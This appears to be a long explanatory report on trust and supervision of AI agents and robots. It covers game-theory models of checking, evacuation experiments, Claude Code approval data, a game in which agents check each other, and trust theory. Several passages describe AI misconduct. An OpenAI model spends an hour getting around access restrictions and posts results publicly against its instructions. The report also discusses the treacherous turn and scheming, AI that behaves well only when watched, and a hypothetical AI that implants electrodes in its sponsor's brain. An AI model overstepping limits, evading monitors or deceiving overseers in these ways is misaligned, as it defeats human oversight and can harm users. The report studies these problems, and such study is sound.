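| User's strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
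|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4.00 / 3.50 | −0.80 / 3.90 |
| Never adopts | 0 / −0.50 | 0 / 0 |
| Tit-for-tat: adopts at first, checks every round | 3.50 / 3.50 | −0.58 / 0.39 |
| Checks less after three good rounds | 3.76 / 3.50 | −0.58 / 0.39 |
| Checks less after three bad rounds | 3.50 / 3.50 | −0.32 / 0.39 |

If users never check, a developer earns 0.4 units more by being unsafe. If users check, they leave after one bad round and the developer loses nearly everything. A few users who check can therefore protect everyone else. With these numbers, and if everyone at least tries the system, developers do better by being safe when at least about 11 percent of users follow one of the three strategies that involve checking.

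But each of those users would be better off letting others check. When all developers are safe, a user who never checks gets 4 units and a user who checks gets less. If too many users stop checking, developers can profit from being unsafe. A penalty larger than the 0.5 units that safety costs removes this problem, because being unsafe then loses money even if nobody checks.

Bashir and colleagues first studied populations of 100 users and 100 developers who copied successful strategies. Users who checked less after a run of good or bad rounds were common when a check cost less than about 0.2 units, and including them increased adoption at every cost of checking. With a penalty of 1 unit, users who always adopt became the most common, since they could rely on the penalty to keep developers acting safely.

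They also tracked how very large populations changed on average, with the penalty at 0.1. When checks cost little, developers became safe. When a check cost 0.5 units, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less, developers became less safe, and users started checking more again. When a check cost 1 unit, most users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology.

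The good result with low-cost checks may not last. According to the paper's stability conditions, a market where everyone adopts safe systems without checking can last only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. With a smaller penalty, safety depends on users who keep checking, and they have a reason to stop as long as checking costs anything.

Large penalties may not rescue a market that has already failed. In the model, if unsafe systems harm users, a market where developers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems is stable whatever the penalty. Only developers with users incur the penalty, and a developer that makes its system safe before anyone will use it loses 0.5 units and gains nothing. Something else would have to bring users back, such as an independent audit that they could read for free.

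### Learning by trial and error

In another version, users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each learner estimates what each strategy is worth. After trying a strategy, it moves that strategy's estimate 5 percent of the way toward the payoff it just received. It usually chooses the strategy with the highest estimate, but picks one at random 1 percent of the time.

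With the penalty still at 0.1, development stayed safe at higher checking costs than in the copying versions. When a check cost 1 unit, many users stopped checking, but enough still checked occasionally to keep development safe. At 1.5 units, more developers became unsafe and more users left. At 2 units, both safety and adoption collapsed.

More exploration made safety last longer. When learners picked a strategy at random 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2 units. Random choices alone would keep about 6 percent of users on a strategy that includes checking, more than half of the 11 percent needed. Faster learning had the opposite effect because users gave up checking sooner. When they moved their estimates by 20 percent each time, all developers were unsafe and nobody adopted once checks cost 1.5 units.

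Bashir and colleagues gave developers only two strategies, always safe or always unsafe, so their results don't show what happens if a developer builds trust and then cuts safety. Suppose a developer in the table's example is safe for three rounds, then becomes unsafe once the user starts checking only a quarter of the time. The developer earns about 24 units over ten rounds, compared with 35 for staying safe, because saving 0.4 units a round isn't worth the risk of losing a customer who brings in 3.5 a round. Checking even 4 percent of later rounds would be enough to deter the switch. An unsafe shortcut that saved far more money would change this result.

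### The treacherous turn

The concern that an AI system might behave well until people stop watching is older than these models. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes researchers who test a new AI in a closed environment. The AI cooperates and behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it. Once it is strong enough, it starts to pursue its own goals "without warning or provocation". Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

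Perret and colleagues connect their exploiter to a more recent term, scheming, in which an AI system appears to share people's goals during training but pursues others once nobody watches it closely. In their model, the cost of a test corresponds to the cost of auditing the system. They suggest setting the payoffs from experiments on controlling AI but have not yet done so, so their current numbers can't be used to decide how often to audit a real system.

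The helpful coffee robot and the exploiter can have the same record, because both start to deviate when people check less. But when the coffee robot deviates, its supervisor still gets the coffee, whereas the exploiter's partner gets a fake. As with the delivery robot, the supervisor can't tell from good behavior under close checking whether a robot is helpful or exploitative.

Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to the coffee robot, because the AI finds a more effective way to reach its goal that its supervisor didn't expect. The AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Once it is intelligent enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. It may not have planned to betray the sponsor while it was being useful. Its stated goal leaves out nearly everything the sponsor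 cares about, but this made no difference until the AI could do something drastic. Similarly, a shorter route to the meeting room is harmless only if the robot takes into account whatever the supervisor would mind, such as wet floors or a sleeping colleague.

### What the threat of discovery can't deter

The repeated games are somewhat reassuring. An exploiter does better by staying honest, even without good intentions, if it can gain only a little from each betrayal, has a long and profitable relationship to lose, and has a partner who keeps testing it at random. This holds only if the agent cares about its future dealings and discovery would leave it worse off.

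The first condition can be expressed with the discount factor, δ. In the endless version of the parcel game, let p be the chance that the trusting partner tests a parcel. From the moment it has gained trust, an exploiter's total is 2 / (1 − δ(1 − p)), and that of an honest trader who never tests is 1 / (1 − δ). Exploiting is better if

δ < 1 / (1 + p)

With p at 25 percent, this means a discount factor below 0.8. A trader with a discount factor below 0.5 would cheat even if the partner tested every parcel, because the 2 units now would be worth more to it than what it would lose later.

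An AI system might also have little stake in the relationship because it expects its developers to replace it soon, which makes the game short. Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its successor to have similar goals. The threat of losing all future cooperation would then not affect it, however carefully people checked.

The second condition fails if the agent becomes powerful enough. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, explains that a weaker agent may prefer to cooperate and trade because that is the best way to get what it wants. Beyond some level of capability, it could take what it wants by force or resist being shut down. In the parcel game, an agent caught cheating gets nothing for the rest of the game. If it could keep taking 2 units a round after being caught, no rate of testing would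 deter it.

The third condition is that no single betrayal is worth too much. With 47 rounds left, an honest, trusting trader can expect to earn about 44 more units, so an exploiter would betray its partner for a single opportunity worth more than that, even if it were certain to be caught and lose the relationship.

Testing also comes too late to prevent the harm, because the receiver finds a fake only after it arrives. This is acceptable when the receiver loses 2 units to a fake and the partner can make up the loss over the following weeks. If one action could do permanent damage, the supervisor would have to approve it beforehand, as with the delivery robot's plans, or not give the system the means to do it.

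## How much people and AI agents reduce their checking in practice

In the parcel game, a trusting trader who finds one fake never trusts that partner again. People can be far more forgiving. In one experiment, participants who had seen a robot lose its way still followed it minutes later in a staged fire. Experienced users of an AI coding agent approve fewer of its actions in advance than new users do, but stop it more often while it works. Most studies of this kind recorded whether people followed, approved or interrupted the system, not how much they trusted it.

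### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it do an ordinary job badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room. For some participants, it went to the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

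Participants then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway with exit signs that they had entered through.

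R&D World (2016) reports that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. By subtraction, 11 of the other 16, who took part in smaller tests of different kinds of failure, also followed it. Some did so even when it pointed them toward a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

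All thirteen people who had seen poor guidance followed the robot, but with so small a group, the result is statistically compatible with up to a quarter of such people refusing.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. Participants may have known that they weren't in real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They may also have followed it out of politeness, or been young enough to be unusually trusting of technology.

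The building's layout may also explain why participants followed the robot. The marked exit was back the way they had come, through the smoky hallway, while the robot pointed to a back exit. Even a participant who thought the robot was useless might have chosen the back exit to avoid the smoke. Testing a group in the same smoke without a robot would show how many people choose that exit anyway.

Participants could also reasonably have treated the two jobs as different, since a robot that is bad at finding a conference room may still have the right exit programmed into it. This would fit Georgia Tech's report that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

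The experiment measured whether people followed the robot on one occasion. Following it is a form of reliance, but doesn't show how much they trusted the robot or whether they would have checked its work with time to do so.

### Weaker results on a screen

Later studies found that a robot's mistakes do matter to people. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation that Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 experiment, ran with a colleague. Remote participants followed a robot to a meeting room, and for some of them it made mistakes on the way. After an emergency began, the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right. In some versions, a crowd ran to the left.

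The researchers compared a robot that led people all the way to the exit with a team of robots that stood along the route, each pointing to the next robot.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
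| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the leading robot reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd, and by at least 33 points when there was one. People seem to have given the robot's record more weight when they had another reason to doubt the robot.

The robot in the 2016 experiment pointed, so the closest match in the table is the 19 percent who followed pointing robots after a mistake. In the real building, everyone who had seen the robot make a mistake still followed it. The smoke and alarm may explain the gap, as may the awkwardness of ignoring a robot that an experimenter has just introduced. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his group's attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots.

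In 2021, Wagner knew of only one other evacuation experiment with people and a physical robot. In that experiment, by Boukas and colleagues, the robot persuaded about 12 percent of evacuees to follow it. Their setup was different, so this doesn't refute the 2016 result, but it means no other laboratory had repeated that result by then. Wagner (2024) still concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots.

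In another simulated evacuation, reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that when a robot directed people a different way from the crowd, they were more likely to follow it if it gave reasons. Following the robot helps them only if its directions are right.

Asking people about their trust afterward may not show why they behaved as they did. Wagner writes that evacuees' recorded movements often conflict with what they say they did.

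### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

An evacuation happens once, while a programmer may use the same AI agent several times a day for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

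People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent among those with about 750 sessions. The increase was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users steadily build up trust. The pattern resembles the coffee experiment, where people monitored less when they trusted more, but Anthropic did not measure trust.

More experienced users, however, interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic counts a turn as one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. The technology news site The Decoder says these results show that experienced users don't intervene much more often, although their rate was nearly double. Even experienced users let about 91 percent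 of turns run without interrupting.

These figures compare groups of users at different stages, so they don't show that individuals changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days after that date. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

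The switch to automatic approval could also explain the rise in interruptions. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, but with automatic approval they have to interrupt it. Suppose a user's interruption rate depends only on whether automatic approval is on, and all sessions have the same number of turns. To produce the rise from 5 to 9 percent, users would have to interrupt about 1 percent of turns with manual approval and 21 percent with automatic approval. That difference is large enough that other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

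From August to December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other developers had built with Claude. It found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Possible reasons are that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

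### Telling good supervision from neglect

Experienced users may be supervising better, even though they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions by agents built with Claude are irreversible. Having to approve every harmless step wastes most of a user's attention, and the user may start to approve requests without reading them. Letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong could catch more problems with less effort.

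But a user who neglects to check the agent's work can have the same interruption rate. Suppose two users each let an agent run for 100 turns, 10 of which go wrong, and each user interrupts nine times. One stops eight bad turns and one good one, and so misses two problems. The other interrupts eight good turns because the agent is slow or the requirements have changed, stops one bad turn, and so misses nine problems.

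People interrupt Claude for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32 percent as attempts to correct it or add missing technical context. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7 percent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed their requirements (5 percent). If the mix is the same for experienced users, they stop Claude to correct it or add context in about 3 percent of turns.

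Interruption counts also don't include people who watch and find nothing wrong, so someone who reads the agent's output closely for an hour looks the same in these data as someone who isn't watching.

Several other kinds of data would help to separate good supervision from neglect:

- which turns went wrong, according to someone other than the user, and how many of those the user stopped
- how many errors people found later, for new and experienced users on equally difficult tasks
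- how often users refused an action when asked, and how long they looked at it first
- how the same people's habits changed from their first session onward

Researchers could also plant harmless errors in the agent's work and see who notices them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* links records of Claude Code sessions to productivity measures from the code-hosting site GitHub. Linking those records to later bug fixes would come closer to showing what users had missed.

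Approval rates also don't show how carefully people check. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, highlights an approval rate of 93 percent, but users could approve that many requests either because they had read each one and found it acceptable or because they had stopped reading.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require people to approve every action. Its data show that many experienced users have moved away from approving each action, but do not show that these users catch the errors that matter. Anthropic also sells the agent, so rules that slowed its customers down would affect its business.

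### Other evidence about people who supervise agents

Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. That fits the rise in automatic approval, but these developers could be accepting more code because they have better judgment, make better requests or read less carefully.

Anthropic (2026) also let three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. More than half of conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were often active in these conversations, but they could adapt a document without checking whether it was right.

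Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an agent misleads them. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attack had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé could bias the agent's recommendation.

Only 8.6 percent of participants (about 26 people) noticed an attack, and 2.7 percent identified it correctly. Yet 97 percent said they trusted AI agents, and 75.3 percent felt confident they could recognize AI risks. In some tasks, people with relevant expertise were more likely to be misled. Li and colleagues think these participants focused on how the agent worked and looked less closely at what it produced.

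In this study, participants with a "security mindset", a habit of skepticism and independent judgment, noticed attacks more often than other participants and gave agents slightly lower trust scores (3.68 compared with 3.96). Because the scores were so close, a trust questionnaire would be a poor way to identify people who notice attacks.

The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so people probably notice ordinary mistakes more often. The study also doesn't show whether people become less attentive over months of use. But it casts doubt on whether people who are free to intervene will do so when it matters. Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, apparently because they saw the warnings as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and make the problem easy to verify.

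### AI agents that pay to check each other

AI agents increasingly work in teams and have to decide how much to check one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied this with a survival game in which an agent gives something up each time it checks another.

Four agents, A, B, C and D, each know the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. To escape, they need a password made up of all four answers. They can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do nothing, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it itself. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

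The model under test plays A, B and C. D follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer. The others can only infer D's errors from conflicting endorsements or a teammate's death.

Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, to separate trust from general caution. The table shows the average number of checks per game, only for games in which D was right. The reductions are calculated from Chen's figures.

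| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | Reduction | D wrong only in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less when D was always right. Chen describes this as trust in a proven partner, but the counts include checks on every teammate. Based on the published shares of checks aimed at D, D accounts for less than a third of the reduction for each of these models. Most of the reduction came from fewer checks on the other teammates, which were copies of the same model. The agents may also have learned to coordinate as a team. In one game, an Opus agent's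 stated reason was that everyone had been escaping in a single round.

### After a teammate's mistake

When D failed in the first game, there was no trust to lose yet. For three of the four capable models, the failure limited how far checking fell over the next ten good games. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did with no memory. Chen says checking generally settled above the level for a reliable partner, but Sonnet's level was almost the same in both cases (2.19 and 2.20).

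A better test of losing trust is a version in which D was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus made 2.51 checks per game, up from 1.33 when D was always right, and Sonnet made 2.87, up from 2.20. Both still checked about half as much as they did without memory.

The models also differed in whom they checked. After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at D, compared with 7 percent without memory. Opus and Sonnet still aimed about a quarter of theirs at D, so when they became more cautious, they also did extra checks on teammates that had made no mistake.

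Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Checking fell within a few games when a partner had a clean record, but only gradually when the partner had failed at the start. With most models, it did not fall to the level for a reliable partner within the 11 games.

Chen also reports that two failures in a row caused more lasting suspicion than two failures spread apart. When the failures were in a row, the Claude models aimed a larger share of their checks at D but made about the same number of checks in total. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D after two failures in a row, compared with 24 percent when the failures were apart. It made 2.13 checks per game when the failures were in a row and 2.11 when they were apart, while Opus made 2.23 and 2.27.

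GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every version of the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, earned the fewest. In the versions where D made mistakes, almost all of Flash's deaths came from rounds when nobody submitted a password. Chen therefore argues that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. This argument holds where waiting is dangerous, and the game was designed to make it so. D was also wrong in at most 3 of 11 games and, unlike the exploiter in the parcel game, could not wait for its teammates to stop checking.

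Like Perret and colleagues, Chen defines trust as reduced checking and makes no claim about what the models represent internally. The experiment therefore measures only checking, and it is small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

### OpenAI withdraws access and restores part of it

A company can also respond to a failure by taking away an agent's freedom to act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and then saw behavior that its earlier tests had not revealed.

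In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results publicly as the benchmark instructed. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

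After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use. It explains that each step a model takes can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something nobody would approve. A user who approved each action separately could therefore miss the problem.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

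OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It doesn't give a detection rate, and it notes that the model may not repeat its behavior in a replay.

OpenAI restored limited internal access after these tests, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then. It described access and monitoring, but not how much its staff trusted the model or whether they had been checking it less before the incidents. In the coffee planner, a robot that regains trust also gets less monitoring, but OpenAI monitored this model more after restoring access than it had before.

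OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often without weakening the safeguards. A fall in interruptions could mean fewer false alarms or more missed violations. To find out which, OpenAI would have to review a sample of the sessions the monitor allowed to continue.

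## When trust in a deviating robot is warranted

OpenAI restored some of its model's access only after new tests, whereas a supervisor who stops watching a robot because it has done well so far may have much weaker grounds for trust. A hundred successful coffee deliveries are a good reason to expect another, but not a good reason to assume that the robot keeps to routes the supervisor would approve. The supervisor also needs more evidence when a failure would do more harm. Twenty successful shortcuts may be enough if the worst outcome is cold coffee, but far too few if the robot could ruin a server room.

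### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a particular contract. A contract can be anything a person counts on the system to do, such as give correct answers, protect privacy or treat groups of people equally. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can do so and accept the risk of being wrong. Robert Hoffman, a researcher they quote, trusts his word processor with simple documents but is sure it will crash on long ones with many images.

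The office supervisor may trust the robot to keep two contracts, delivering the coffee and using only routes they would approve. The trust-aware robot keeps the first whenever nobody stops it, but breaks the second each time it takes a shortcut the supervisor would reject. After 100 errands, a supervisor who checks only that the cup has arrived has 100 observations of whether the robot delivers and none of whether it uses approved routes.

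Jacovi and colleagues recommend that developers state which contracts a system keeps, so that people don't assume others. The robot's developer could explain that it delivers coffee by whatever route it calculates to be most efficient. The supervisor could then send it for coffee but keep it out of the server room. This distrust is warranted if it results from the system's inability to keep the contract, and it lets people use an imperfect robot where it works.

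A robot that fails half of its errands can still deserve trust on some of them. If it fails only when it has to use the elevator, a supervisor who knows this can rely on it for errands that stay on one floor.

### Trust that is right by luck

On this account, trust in a contract is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes the trust, so that changing the ability would change the trust too. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program with a polished interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good interface and an accurate model, so people who judge the model by its interface will often be right. But these people would trust the model just as much if the company made it worse and left the interface alone, so their trust is unwarranted even while the model is accurate. In a study by Ghassemi and colleagues, an interface made doctors more confident in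 a medical tool without making them significantly more accurate.

A more common standard is whether trust matches performance. Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers often describe appropriate trust this way but have not agreed on a definition. The two standards can give different answers about whether trust is warranted.

Suppose a robot completes 90 percent of its errands, and a supervisor guesses that figure because he likes its friendly voice. A colleague keeps a tally but counts every failure twice, and arrives at 82 percent. Then a faulty update cuts the robot's success rate to 60 percent. The supervisor still believes 90 percent, while the colleague's figure falls to 43 percent. The supervisor's trust was accurate before the update, but only by luck. The colleague's trust was too low both times, but it was warranted because it fell when the robot got worse. Ideally, a supervisor's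 trust would be accurate and would change when the robot's reliability changes.

Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's ability to keep the contract, and measuring it again. For a robot that deviates, they would have to test each contract separately. To test trust in its routes, they could replace a robot that always complies with one that takes shortcuts, and ask people how likely the robot is to use an approved route. People who sometimes watch would eventually notice the difference. But if the new robot took shortcuts only when it could tell that no one was watching, their trust in its routes would stay the same, and so would be unwarranted.

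### Testing the robot or looking inside it

A supervisor who wants better evidence can test the robot or try to find out how it makes decisions. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust requires testing, and that understanding a system's inner workings is neither necessary nor enough. Shen treats an AI system as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, with any randomness counted as part of the input. A contract specifies the tasks, the conditions in which they will arise and a standard for success. Anyone who can run the system at will can check whether it meets that standard. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker until they learn to trust it.

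Understanding how a simple program works may be enough to trust it, but programmers also run complicated programs to see what happens. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

The trust-aware robot's planner chooses a plan according to the trust level, so the developer can set trust to the highest level, simulate one errand and see the shortcut. The supervisor sees only the errands that come up, and can't learn from the robot's early compliance what it will do at a trust level it hasn't reached.

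One objection is that testers have to know which inputs matter. Suppose a robot has learned to behave differently when the lights are off, because people are usually away then. If nobody thinks to test it in the dark, it can pass every test and still misbehave at night. Someone who could see how it chose its routes might notice that the lights affected them. In the trust-aware planner, the monitoring probability is part of the cost formula, so anyone who reads the formula can see that the choice of route may depend on that probability.

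Shen accepts that looking inside a model can take less data than testing it and is especially good at revealing faults. For example, if a model recognizes pictures of chocolate sauce by detecting spoons, it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon. Looking inside also helps when nobody has defined the contract precisely, as with "routes I would approve". Shen would still prefer to define the contract first and then build a system to keep it.

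Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, disagree with Shen about how much people need to understand. They argue that trust is justified only if the robot's abilities meet people's expectations and the robot communicates enough for people to understand its behavior. They also warn that explanations from language models can be convincing but false, and that too much information can overwhelm people. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

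Explanations can make trust less accurate. Shen cites research in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation supports warranted trust only if the person understands how the system actually reasons and that reasoning meets the person's standards. A supervisor could use an explanation to decide what to test, then run the tests to estimate how often the robot fails.

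### How much risk a shortcut is worth

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest a way to keep a robot that is unsure of its model from seeking complete trust. Its designer could make unobserved failures carry a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. They write that whether this works depends on the values chosen. They didn't build this version, but their published costs show how it might work.

On the rubble errand, the robot saves 481 units by deviating. Let p be the chance that its shortcut fails unseen and F the loss from that failure, in the same units. Deviating is worthwhile on average only if p × F is less than 481. If F is 2,000, p must be below about 24 percent. If F is 100,000, perhaps because the robot damages equipment, p must be below about 0.5 percent. Both values of F are hypothetical.

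Most shortcuts save far less. The meeting-room errand saves 6 units, so with a failure cost of 2,000 the shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of failure is below 0.3 percent. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its map should take the shortcut on the rubble errand but not on this one.

Even when a robot should take a shortcut, it may be worth having a supervisor watch. In the coffee experiment, watching an errand cost about 3 units. If the supervisor would stop every failing trip in time and no others, watching is worthwhile when the chance of failure times its cost (p × F) is more than that. With a failure cost of 2,000, the chance of failure must be above 0.15 percent. On the rubble errand, if that chance is between 0.15 and 24 percent, the robot should take the shortcut and the supervisor should watch it. A robot that persuaded the supervisor to look away in that range would make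 the team worse off.

Adding a penalty to the existing planner may not be enough to achieve this. A robot that became more careful and complied every time would still end up with a supervisor who rarely watches. If the expected route could also fail, the robot would need a way to keep the supervisor's attention, such as telling them how unsure it is. The planner's trust rules don't include a message that lowers trust.

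### What a clean record proves

A supervisor rarely knows the chance of failure and has to estimate it from the robot's record. Suppose they have watched 20 shortcuts and all succeeded. If the true failure rate were 14 percent, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5 percent. The supervisor can therefore rule out higher failure rates with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. After n successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

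This is a cautious upper limit, not the most likely rate. A supervisor who at first considered every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance of failure on the next trip at 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent. But when a failure could do serious harm, it makes sense to consider how high the failure rate could still be. The table shows how many successes in a row are needed to bring the upper limit below the acceptable chance of failure.

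| Saving from the shortcut | Cost of a failure | Acceptable chance of failure | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 | 2,000 | 24% | 11 |
| 481 | 100,000 | 0.48% | 622 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.006% | about 50,000 |

The errands in the last row would take about 200 years at one per working day, so no supervisor can justify that shortcut by watching the robot. Making failures less harmful would be easier, for example by putting a lid on the cup or keeping the robot away from the servers.

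Which trips count as evidence depends on the contract. Under the planner's usual policy, the supervisor sees about a third of the robot's shortcuts, so 20 sightings imply about 60 shortcuts in total. If the supervisor let the robot finish every time and the coffee always arrived, all 60 are evidence about delivery, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 5 percent. Only the 20 sightings are evidence about what the robot does along the way. A trip that the supervisor stops is not evidence of whether the plan would have worked.

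The calculation also assumes that the watched trips resemble the later ones. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a record supports trust only if its cases match those in which the person will rely on the system. Twenty trips through the same clear passage are closer to one test of the robot's map than to twenty. If the map is wrong about another corridor, the supervisor won't learn that from repeated trips through this one.

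Above all, the robot has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, unlike the delivery robot that kept to the safe plan only because of random checks. Researchers reported in 2025 that AI models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. If a system behaves better when it expects to be watched, watched trips can't establish any limit on how often it fails at other times.

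### When to ask before acting

A robot with a short record can limit the risk by proposing its plan and letting the supervisor decide. Zahedi and Sreedharan compare their remark about uncertain robots to an earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) on when a robot would accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot whose goal is whatever its human partner wants, but which is uncertain how much the person would value a certain action. The robot can act at once without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

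Suppose the coffee robot thinks its shortcut has a 95 percent chance of harmlessly saving the supervisor 6 units and a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, perhaps because the floor is wet. Taking the shortcut at once is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7 units on average, and switching off is worth zero. If the supervisor knows whether the floor is wet and always decides correctly, waiting for the supervisor's decision is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 units on average, because the robot takes the shortcut only when it is harmless.

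If the person always decides correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting for the decision, and it does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. When the person presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was bad, so it has no reason to resist.

The supervisor can make mistakes, though, so let e be the chance that they decide wrongly, whether or not the shortcut is harmless. The table shows how large e can be before the robot should stop asking.

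| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a supervisor who never errs | Asking is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 5.7 | 47% |
| 1% | 4.94 | 5.94 | 14% |
| 0% | 6 | 6 | never better |

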